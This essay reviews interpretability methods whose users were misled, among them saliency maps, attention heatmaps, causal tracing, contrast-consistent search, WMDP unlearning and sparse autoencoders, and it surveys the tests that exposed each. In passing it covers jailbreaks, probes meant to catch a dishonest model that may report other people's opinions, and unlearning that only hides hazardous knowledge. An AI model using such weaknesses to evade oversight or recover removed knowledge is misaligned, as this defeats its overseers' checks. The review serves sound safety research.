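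Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks to research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Like the change at Google DeepMind, this is more informative than neglect by outside engineers, because both teams have expertise and access to models that other practitioners often lack. It is still not clear evidence against the older research. Lindsey explains the change partly by the urgency of current problems, and a team can postpone useful long-term work when something more urgent comes up.

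Some newer methods also take less work to try. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether people could use a model's individual neurons directly, without training a probe or a sparse autoencoder. In models with public weights, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

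A company with plenty of labelled examples therefore has a good reason to keep using a trained classifier. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden in a model has no such examples, and might benefit from the neurons. If auditors with access to a model's weights still ignore tools like this in a few years, even though they take few resources to use, that will be much stronger evidence against the tools than the lack of use that Casper described in 2023.

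## Which popular methods later misled their users?

Researchers can be wrong to adopt a method. Five techniques for understanding or controlling AI models became popular before tests cast doubt on something users believed about the techniques. These are well-known failures, so they can't show how often popular methods fail, but they can help us work out what the users missed and whether they could have noticed it.

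### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which here measures how much the model's score for an answer such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to look noisy, and researchers invented many alternatives. Guided backpropagation, for example, calculates the gradient by working backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero along the way.

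Saliency maps were already popular when *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cited 14 recent papers that had contributed to them. One team had used guided backpropagation in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images. But nobody had a good way to tell whether a map was right, and researchers often judged methods by how convincing the pictures looked.

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the input. At each stage they made a new map for the same image and compared it with the original map.

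They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the labels (theirs gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images), but it learns nothing about how images relate to their true labels and does no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should therefore look different from those of a normally trained network.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions using one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight in the network was random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed, but they still highlighted parts of the image that a person would find plausible.

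Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, had mixed results. Their maps show which pixels count for an answer and which count against it. That information became worthless almost as soon as the researchers randomised the model's top layers. Its correlation with the original map fell to zero, but the bird was still visible in the map.

The maps that failed looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird". But if a user would see much the same outline whether or not the map reflected the network, the outline is almost no evidence that it does (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

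*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualifies what *Sanity Checks* found about guided backpropagation, arguing that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. When a photo contains a single object, a good map and a meaningless one might both outline it. The researchers therefore made images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained the model to use only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. So the method does not always ignore the model, but someone who applies it to an ordinary photo of a bird still can't tell from the map whether it ignored the model in that case.

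Saliency maps remained in use, and the randomisation test became popular too. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each propose a new way of explaining image classifiers and check that its maps change when the network is randomised. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that guided backpropagation had done very well on other measures of quality, which suggests that those measures were missing something. The randomisation test rules out maps that ignore the network, but a map can depend on the network and still be a poor guide to it. Most of the highlighting tools that Casper and colleagues tested in 2023 struggled to beat an edge detector.

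### Attention weights

Language researchers had a different kind of heatmap, based on attention. Attention is a component that lets a network rely more on some words than on others. It calculates a weight for each word, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on a weighted average of the words' internal representations. Attention improved performance on many tasks, and by 2019 nearly every neural network for language used it. It also seemed to explain a network's decisions without extra work, since anyone could colour the words by weight to show which ones the network had apparently relied on.

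Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a 2016 paper that summed up the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They cite six papers that made similar claims, the earliest from 2015, and mention that one of the pair had too. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption.

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights show which words mattered to a model's prediction. They mainly used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. If attention weights do show which words mattered, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, such as the gradient or the effect of deleting a word. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the BiLSTM, the average agreement between attention and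 gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. For a simpler network that processes each word separately and then averages the results, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

This difference suggests that the problem arises because a BiLSTM mixes information about the surrounding words into its representation of each word before applying attention. A large weight on "waste" might therefore reflect other words in the sentence.

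Jain and Wallace also changed the weights to see whether the answer would change. In one example, a network correctly judged a film review to be negative and gave a lot of weight to the word "waste". They found a different set of weights, concentrated on words such as "was", that led to practically the same answer. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found alternative weights that barely changed the answer for many texts in most of their datasets. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving weight off them did change the answer.

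Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results about gradients but not the argument from alternative weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other weights, so replacing them by hand breaks a connection that the original explanation depended on. A search can also find alternatives easily, because it can adjust 179 weights (the average length of a film review in the data) to reproduce a single number, and can do so separately for each review. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one wrong.

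They proposed several better tests. One checked whether the network needed attention at all, by giving every word the same weight. On two news datasets this made almost no difference to the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Changing the weights in such a network could not show much, because they hardly mattered.

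Another test gave the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not improve its predictions. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores with weights from different sources. The "adversarial" weights came from a BiLSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to make the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention as different as possible.

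| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than the ones the simpler model learned, and on three of the four datasets they were much better than the adversarial ones. So attention contains information about which words matter for a task. People had used heatmaps to make a stronger claim, that the highlighted words were the reason for a particular answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the earlier experiments had not disproved this stronger claim, but did not establish it themselves.

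Later work did not settle the matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants to know which words mattered would use attention, when saliency methods exist for that purpose. Some of those methods had themselves done poorly two years earlier, so this advice also needed care. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied whether showing people attention improved their trust in a model and their reliance on it, using only tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance. They concluded that even on these tasks it does not work as an explanation. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme caution, but points out that attention can still show when a model is focusing on the wrong part of its input.

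People kept using attention to explain models anyway. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes attention "explanations" as in current use across different tasks, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate is unlikely to end soon. Attention itself stayed in use because networks perform better with it, so its popularity, like that of batch normalisation, was not evidence for the explanation.

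### Causal tracing and fact editing

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must have the fact stored somewhere in its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing to find where, and used the results to design ROME, a method for changing individual facts. Its follow-up, MEMIT, changes many facts at once. Each outperformed earlier methods for editing facts.

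Causal tracing involves running the model three times. On the first run, the researcher saves the model's activations. On the second, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer knows what the sentence is about. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" drops from 92.3% to 0.1%. The third run uses the same noise, but the researcher puts back the saved activations for one word at one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, and sees how far the correct answer recovers:

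tracing effect = P(correct answer, with noise and restored activations) − P(correct answer, with noise)

A large effect means the restored activations contain much of the information needed for the answer. On average, the largest effects were in early to middle layers, so ROME edits one of these. In the language model GPT-J, it edits layer 6.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the intuitive assumption that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. They had noticed that many facts did not fit the average tracing result. Tracing located some of them in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, yet ROME could edit those facts too. They therefore edited each of 652 facts that GPT-J got right at nine different layers. They measured success by how much an edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible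 increase.

Edits at layer 6 did not work better for facts that tracing located there, as they should have if tracing finds the right place to edit. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edit's layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One weakness in this comparison is that ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Even on that task, always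 editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

Researchers have suggested that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. If so, tracing shows where information about a fact is during normal processing, but researchers have to test edits to find where they can change the answer.

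This matters beyond ROME because researchers often use editing to check claims about where a model stores information. Hase and colleagues list 14 studies that did so. Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time in the right place and 96% of the time in the wrong one. A successful edit then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, so it barely supports the claim about location. The researcher would also have to show that editing works less well elsewhere. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) addressed the same problem two years later.

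ROME edits facts about as well as its users thought, so they had no reason to stop using it. Tracing also kept some of its value. It had drawn attention to the last word of the subject ("Needle", in the example), and ROME works better on average when it edits the model's representation of that word rather than another. Hase and colleagues thought people had drawn the wrong practical conclusion from the tracing results, not that the results were wrong.

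More recent work also finds that facts do not have one location. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to trace how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and the model reached the answer by several paths. Most of the neurons involved were related to the fact in ways a person could understand. One neuron in a Llama model helped produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

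### Contrast-consistent search

A model's output may not reflect the information it has learned, which makes that information harder to find. The model may repeat a common misconception from its training data or give the answers users want. Ordinary probes need labelled examples, which people cannot provide for questions that only the model can answer.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and made two versions of each, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". They ran both through the model, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average for each kind of answer, so that a probe could not simply detect the word "Yes". They then trained a probe to give each version a probability of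 being true. If p(yes) and p(no) are those probabilities, training minimises the average over all questions of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises contradictions, because the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to one. The second penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives the two statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. The loss rises to 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both, and to 1.45 if it gives 0.9 to both. Burns and colleagues argued that few things inside a model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

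CCS worked well on ordinary datasets. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correction for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher score. They also tried to lower the models' accuracy by starting each prompt with wrong answers to other questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the kind of result people hoped for from a method meant to detect a model's knowledge without relying on its answers.

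Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can satisfy the conditions without tracking truth. For example, a probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, and even a probe that tracks truth can't do better. The same holds for any property that each question either has or lacks.

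They also proved, using a slightly corrected version of the loss, that a CCS probe can be turned into one that gives any other set of answers with the same loss. These results show only that such probes exist. A real probe is a simple function of the activations and may be unable to represent an arbitrary property, so they needed experiments to find out what CCS learns in practice.

In the simplest experiment in "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery", each prompt about a film review ended with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". The probes were supposed to detect whether the review was positive, but their accuracy at this fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of them instead detected which word the prompt contained, with 100% accuracy.

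Few real datasets have the word "banana" inserted at random, so Farquhar and colleagues next added the opinion of a character called Alice to the film reviews. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's. The effect was weaker in one model given extra training to follow instructions, and became similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

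In a subtler version, the probes had to classify texts by topic, and the prompt mentioned that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer about companies, but did not include her answer to the current question. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the answer Alice would give. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values, so a user who trained a single probe could have got either kind.

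This is serious for alignment because a capable model may represent the opinions of many people, including its user and the humans who evaluate it. A probe that reports one of those opinions might look very accurate on questions people can check, then repeat people's mistakes on questions they can't. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be far too many for this. They also cautioned that their own probes might have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer in the prompt, not what Alice believed.

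CCS drew a lot of attention in its first year. Farquhar and colleagues cite five responses, and a citation count would have recorded all of them as uptake, but most raised doubts about the method. One, by Emmons, pointed out that principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, did 97% to 98% as well in the original experiments. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that PCA and CCS usually gave similar answers. PCA ignores whether probabilities add up to one, so the part of CCS that was supposed to identify truth probably contributed little.

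The idea of comparing two answers to the same question survived, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it could still be useful. Work on the method also continued in a more modest form. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) is an attempt to improve it that starts from the premise that the most prominent feature left in the activations may not be knowledge.

### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

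Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. If a model didn't have the dangerous knowledge in the first place, getting past its refusals would be much less useful. Unlearning is an attempt to achieve this by training a finished model to lose knowledge of a particular subject while keeping its other abilities.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to measure progress in unlearning. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop and cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information but safe enough to publish. An unlearning method does well if it lowers a model's score on these questions while keeping its score on general knowledge tests high. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25%.

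Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, which greatly reduced the score. As a further check, they tried to recover the missing knowledge with linear probes and with prompts designed to get around the training, but neither worked. They described unlearning as a possible "concrete path" to reducing misuse.

The WMDP benchmark became a standard way to compare unlearning methods. In May 2026, *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still graded a new method by accuracy on WMDP's questions and on a general knowledge test. By then, researchers had repeatedly found that people could undo unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven such studies, the earliest from 2024. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, also note that knowledge often survives its apparent removal. Nobody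 can read a large model well enough to see why, so they reproduced standard unlearning methods in tiny networks whose weights they could read directly.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the models scored close to 25% on the usual multiple-choice test, about the score expected from guessing. But when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, instead of asking it to choose a letter, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before that training.

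The other nine models may have lost more of their knowledge or still have it in a form that this measurement doesn't detect. The study covers one subject and a set of public models, so a better method may exist or still be possible.

Hiding knowledge is also better than nothing. A model that won't produce an answer may be safe enough for most purposes if its owner keeps the weights private and the public can only chat with it. Hiding knowledge is much less reassuring when anyone can download the weights. A developer who believes the knowledge is gone may also drop other safeguards that are still needed.

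Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That inference is reasonable for a model that nobody has trained to do badly on the subject. But once researchers choose unlearning methods by how much they lower the score, they will also choose methods that lower it without removing any knowledge. WMDP can therefore be a poor test of unlearning even if it remains a fair test of what ordinary models know.

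It is too early to tell whether the November results will reduce the use of unlearning or its benchmark. Some researchers had already turned to filtering the training data to keep models from acquiring dangerous knowledge. Anthropic has tried a method called GRAM, which puts sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. It has not tested GRAM on a model as large as the best current ones or measured the effect on practical tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to ordinary science for these or any other methods to separate the two.

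### What failed, and what users could have noticed

| Method | What held up | What failed | A check users could have run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | It produces clear pictures, and on some tasks they depend on the model | Explanation: the picture shows what the network has learned | Make a map from an untrained network |
| Attention weights | Attention improves predictions, and the weights carry some information | Explanation (still disputed): the highlighted words are the reason for the answer | Shuffle the weights |
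| Causal tracing | ROME changes facts | Explanation: edits work because they are where the model stores the fact | Edit a different layer |
| Contrast-consistent search | Good accuracy on ordinary datasets | Explanation: the probe finds what the model knows | Add an irrelevant word to the prompts |
| Unlearning | Lower benchmark scores | Effect: the knowledge is gone | Measure the knowledge in a second way |

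In four of the five cases, the method did something useful, but users were wrong about why it worked or what its output meant. Only unlearning failed to produce its intended effect. Even there, the methods lowered benchmark scores, but people had described a low score as meaning that the model lacked the knowledge, which is a stronger claim.

None of the tests measured importance directly, but they reduced the importance of contrast-consistent search and unlearning the most. Both methods were meant for situations where the simple version of the claim isn't enough. A probe that is accurate on film reviews is of little use for catching a dishonest model if it may be picking up somebody else's opinion, and knowledge that unlearning merely hides is a problem when someone is determined to find it. Someone who only wants to correct an outdated fact in a model, however, can use ROME without caring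 where the fact was stored.

Ordinary use would not have exposed most of these problems, because the heatmaps looked sensible, the edits worked and the scores fell. The checks in the last column were simple. Most needed only the model, the method's code and someone to ask what the result would look like if the claim were false. For contrast-consistent search, the original paper included a clue, reporting that a version of PCA could often find the same thing.

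Popularity did help in one way, because it gave researchers a reason to look for flaws in the methods. Suppose that 100 groups use a method with a hidden flaw, and each has an independent 2% chance of running the right check and publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them exposes the flaw is then 87%. If nobody reports a problem, the likelihood ratio in the method's favour is about 7.5, which should raise a sceptical reader's confidence in it from 20% to 65%. But if each group assumes that somebody else has already checked, and its chance of exposing the flaw is only 0.1%, the ratio is 1.1 and the reader's confidence should rise only to 22%. Attention heatmaps seem to have been closer to this second case, since researchers had been presenting them as explanations for about four years before Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights.

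## What does the rise and partial fall of sparse autoencoders show?

Attention heatmaps went years without a formal test. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also became popular quickly, but some of the people who had built and released them published discouraging tests within a year and a half. Researchers still use SAEs, though for narrower purposes than many had hoped.

### The method and the hypothesis behind it

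SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model fits in more features than it has activations by giving each one its own direction. In symbols,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the list of n activations for one token, each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is present. According to the hypothesis, m is much larger than n, but almost all of the a's are zero for any given token.

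The zeros are important. The state of a model with only two activations is a point on a sheet of paper, and the model could have three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the point's position shows which one it is and how strong it is. But if all three are equally strong, they cancel out, and the point sits at the centre, as it would if none were present.

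An SAE tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder estimates how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder adds the directions back together:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the encoder can switch a direction off. The columns of W_dec are the directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of the original activations. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

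‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active directions, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild the activations perfectly from directions that mean nothing. Several newer versions enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK, for example, keeps only the k strongest directions for each token and sets the others to zero.

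*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a small Google model with 2,304 activations at each layer. The SAEs had 73,728 directions, 32 times as many, and in one typical setting about 160 of them were active on each token.

The formula rewards accuracy and sparsity but doesn't measure meaning or what the model does with a direction. Users have to assume that the best way to rebuild activations from a few directions is to find the ones the model itself uses.

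### How SAEs spread

Anthropic (2023) argued for SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published that October, on the grounds that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. It applied the method to a very small language model and found directions for things like DNA sequences and legal language. Another team published a similar method at about the same time. Anthropic said it felt for the first time that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

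Researchers then put a lot of engineering into SAEs and tools for using them. By the end of 2024, they had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Google DeepMind had also released Gemma Scope, a large set of trained SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, and another team had released a set for Meta's Llama. For a single layer of one Gemma model, a newcomer could download lists of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million directions. Shared libraries such as SAELens and dictionary_learning made it easier to train new SAEs. On Neuronpedia, a free website, people can type in a sentence and see which directions become active, along with labels for them. SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks, followed in 2025.

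The growth continued after the first bad results. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced Neuronpedia's new collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. Google DeepMind had by then released a second Gemma Scope.

These tools made SAEs much easier to use. Training each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, while downloading a trained SAE takes minutes, so the later users are weaker evidence than one would expect from their number.

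Users also had little evidence for judging whether SAEs worked. Nobody knows what a language model's true features are, so users couldn't check an SAE's features against them. Developers mostly reported reconstruction error and sparsity, which are easy to measure and improve. When Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* in early 2025, they knew of only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task and two in which they had not.

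### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test in which SAEs did badly. The team had invested heavily in SAEs, so it had reason to hope they would do well. The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is faking good behaviour, SAEs should already make some ordinary task easier. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including ones with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt that trick a model into complying.

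The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe uses all of a model's activations, so it can pick up accidental clues in its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE directions has fewer opportunities to do so, provided the directions correspond to real concepts such as danger or violence.

The researchers trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 requests, which included four jailbreaks. Some of the harmless requests contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used 3,850 requests from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and new innocent instructions, such as listing synonyms.

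The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new requests, meaning that it would almost always rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A probe using a single SAE direction could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 directions did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

They wondered whether the SAEs did badly because their training data contained no real conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on new requests when they used the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, so the SAEs were discarding some of the relevant information.

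The SAEs did help the researchers prepare the data. One of the directions that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that the harmless set included questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. They fixed this before training the final probes. The correction made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, because a linear probe trained on the original data might have learned to detect question marks.

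The result doesn't show why the SAEs fell short. They may have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or the model may not have such a concept, in which case the linear probe was combining many smaller clues. Harmful intent also depends partly on the judgement of whoever labels the requests. Whatever the reason, the linear probe was better at detecting harmful requests.

Smith and colleagues set fundamental SAE research aside for the time being and suspected that the field had invested too much in it. They said their own result alone would not have changed their minds, but other teams had recently found that simpler methods did better than SAEs at unlearning and steering. Smith and colleagues also thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

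A rough calculation supports this reasoning. Suppose that a breakthrough method would beat simpler methods on 60% of practical tasks, and a method with only niche uses would do so on 20%. A loss on one task is then half as likely for a breakthrough as for a niche method (40% against 80%), so it lowers a reader's confidence in a breakthrough from 50% to 33%. Three independent losses, in probing, unlearning and steering, would lower it to 11%. Even then, the method would probably have some uses.

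### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task might have been a bad choice for SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues covered 113 datasets with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. Two members of the team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent.

Trying many SAEs on a test and reporting only the best one tends to overestimate how well SAEs perform. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who chooses whichever method does best on separate validation examples. They then compared the practitioner's test scores when choosing from five standard methods with the scores when SAE probes were also an option.

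With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and got slightly worse results on average. The researchers then made the task harder in ways they thought might favour SAEs, either by cutting the training set to as few as two examples or by making one answer much rarer than the other. The practitioner now chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but access to them still did not meaningfully improve results on average.

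They also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, after corrupting up to half the training labels. The SAE probe did no better. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language, it often did worse.

The labels on the directions helped explain some of these failures. An SAE probe for detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence used a direction for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Removing the irrelevant directions made the probe more reliable on new examples. SAEs also helped the researchers find mistakes in the datasets, though simpler methods gave similar results.

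This is strong evidence against using SAEs as a general replacement for ordinary probes. It is weaker evidence against using SAEs on tasks where nobody has labelled examples, since the study gave every method labelled examples.

### Comparing SAEs with partly random ones

SAEs did well on other tests, so people could still believe that SAEs found a model's real features, even if those features were no help in building a classifier. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of that success depended on learning the right directions.

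They first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 at a time to imitate activations. Then they trained four kinds of SAE on the results, giving each the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

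For real models there is no list of true features, so they compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random controls:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training can adjust only when each direction becomes active.
- The frozen encoder has random rules for what activates each direction. Training can adjust the thresholds and the directions themselves.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can change them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.

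If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned a model's features, ordinary SAEs should do far better than these controls. The table gives the main comparison.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random control |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: can a language model predict from a direction's label when it will be active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: can a single direction detect a concept, such as a text's language? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
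| Editing: can a change to the active directions move Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there? | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Reconstruction: how much of the variation in the activations does the SAE explain? | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The controls were less random than one might conclude from these numbers. The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest to the ordinary SAEs, can still learn a good deal, because a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The stricter controls fell further behind on some tests, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variation in the activations and scoring about 0.6 on editing.

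Probing is the exception, because in at least one setting the completely frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of directions, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues describe the study as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on the method, and it does not show that SAEs learn nothing. But it weakens the evidence that had persuaded many users. A direction with a sensible label looks like a discovery, much as an outline of a bird looked like a good explanation of an image classifier. If a partly random SAE produces labels that are nearly as good, sensible labels are little evidence that the directions belong to the model.

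### Unreliable benchmarks and unstable features

Developers had also been using such tests to decide which new version of the SAE was best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) checked whether SAEBench could support those decisions and found serious problems with two of its measures. Both test whether switching off a few directions removes one concept without affecting others. At some settings, SAEs scored worse on them with more training. On artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on one of the two measures than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

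The other measures were better but often too noisy to compare SAEs that differ in one small detail, which is what developers typically use them for. Chanin trained four such versions three times each, starting from different random values. On several measures, a different version scored best in each round. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. A developer who ran the benchmark once could easily publish an improvement that was only luck, and others might then build on it.

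The most reliable measure was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. The older probing test uses only five, and a developer who runs it once for each SAE can trust a difference between two SAEs only if it is at least about 0.035. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary SAEs and their controls is smaller than that.

If SAE directions are a model's own features, training a second SAE on the same model should produce roughly the same directions. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs differing just in their random starting values share only about 30% of their features.

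In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues looked instead at the effect of training data. They compared SAEs trained on activations from 5 million to 50 million tokens with similar ones trained on 500 million. They counted two directions as the same feature only if the two were matched to each other in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each.

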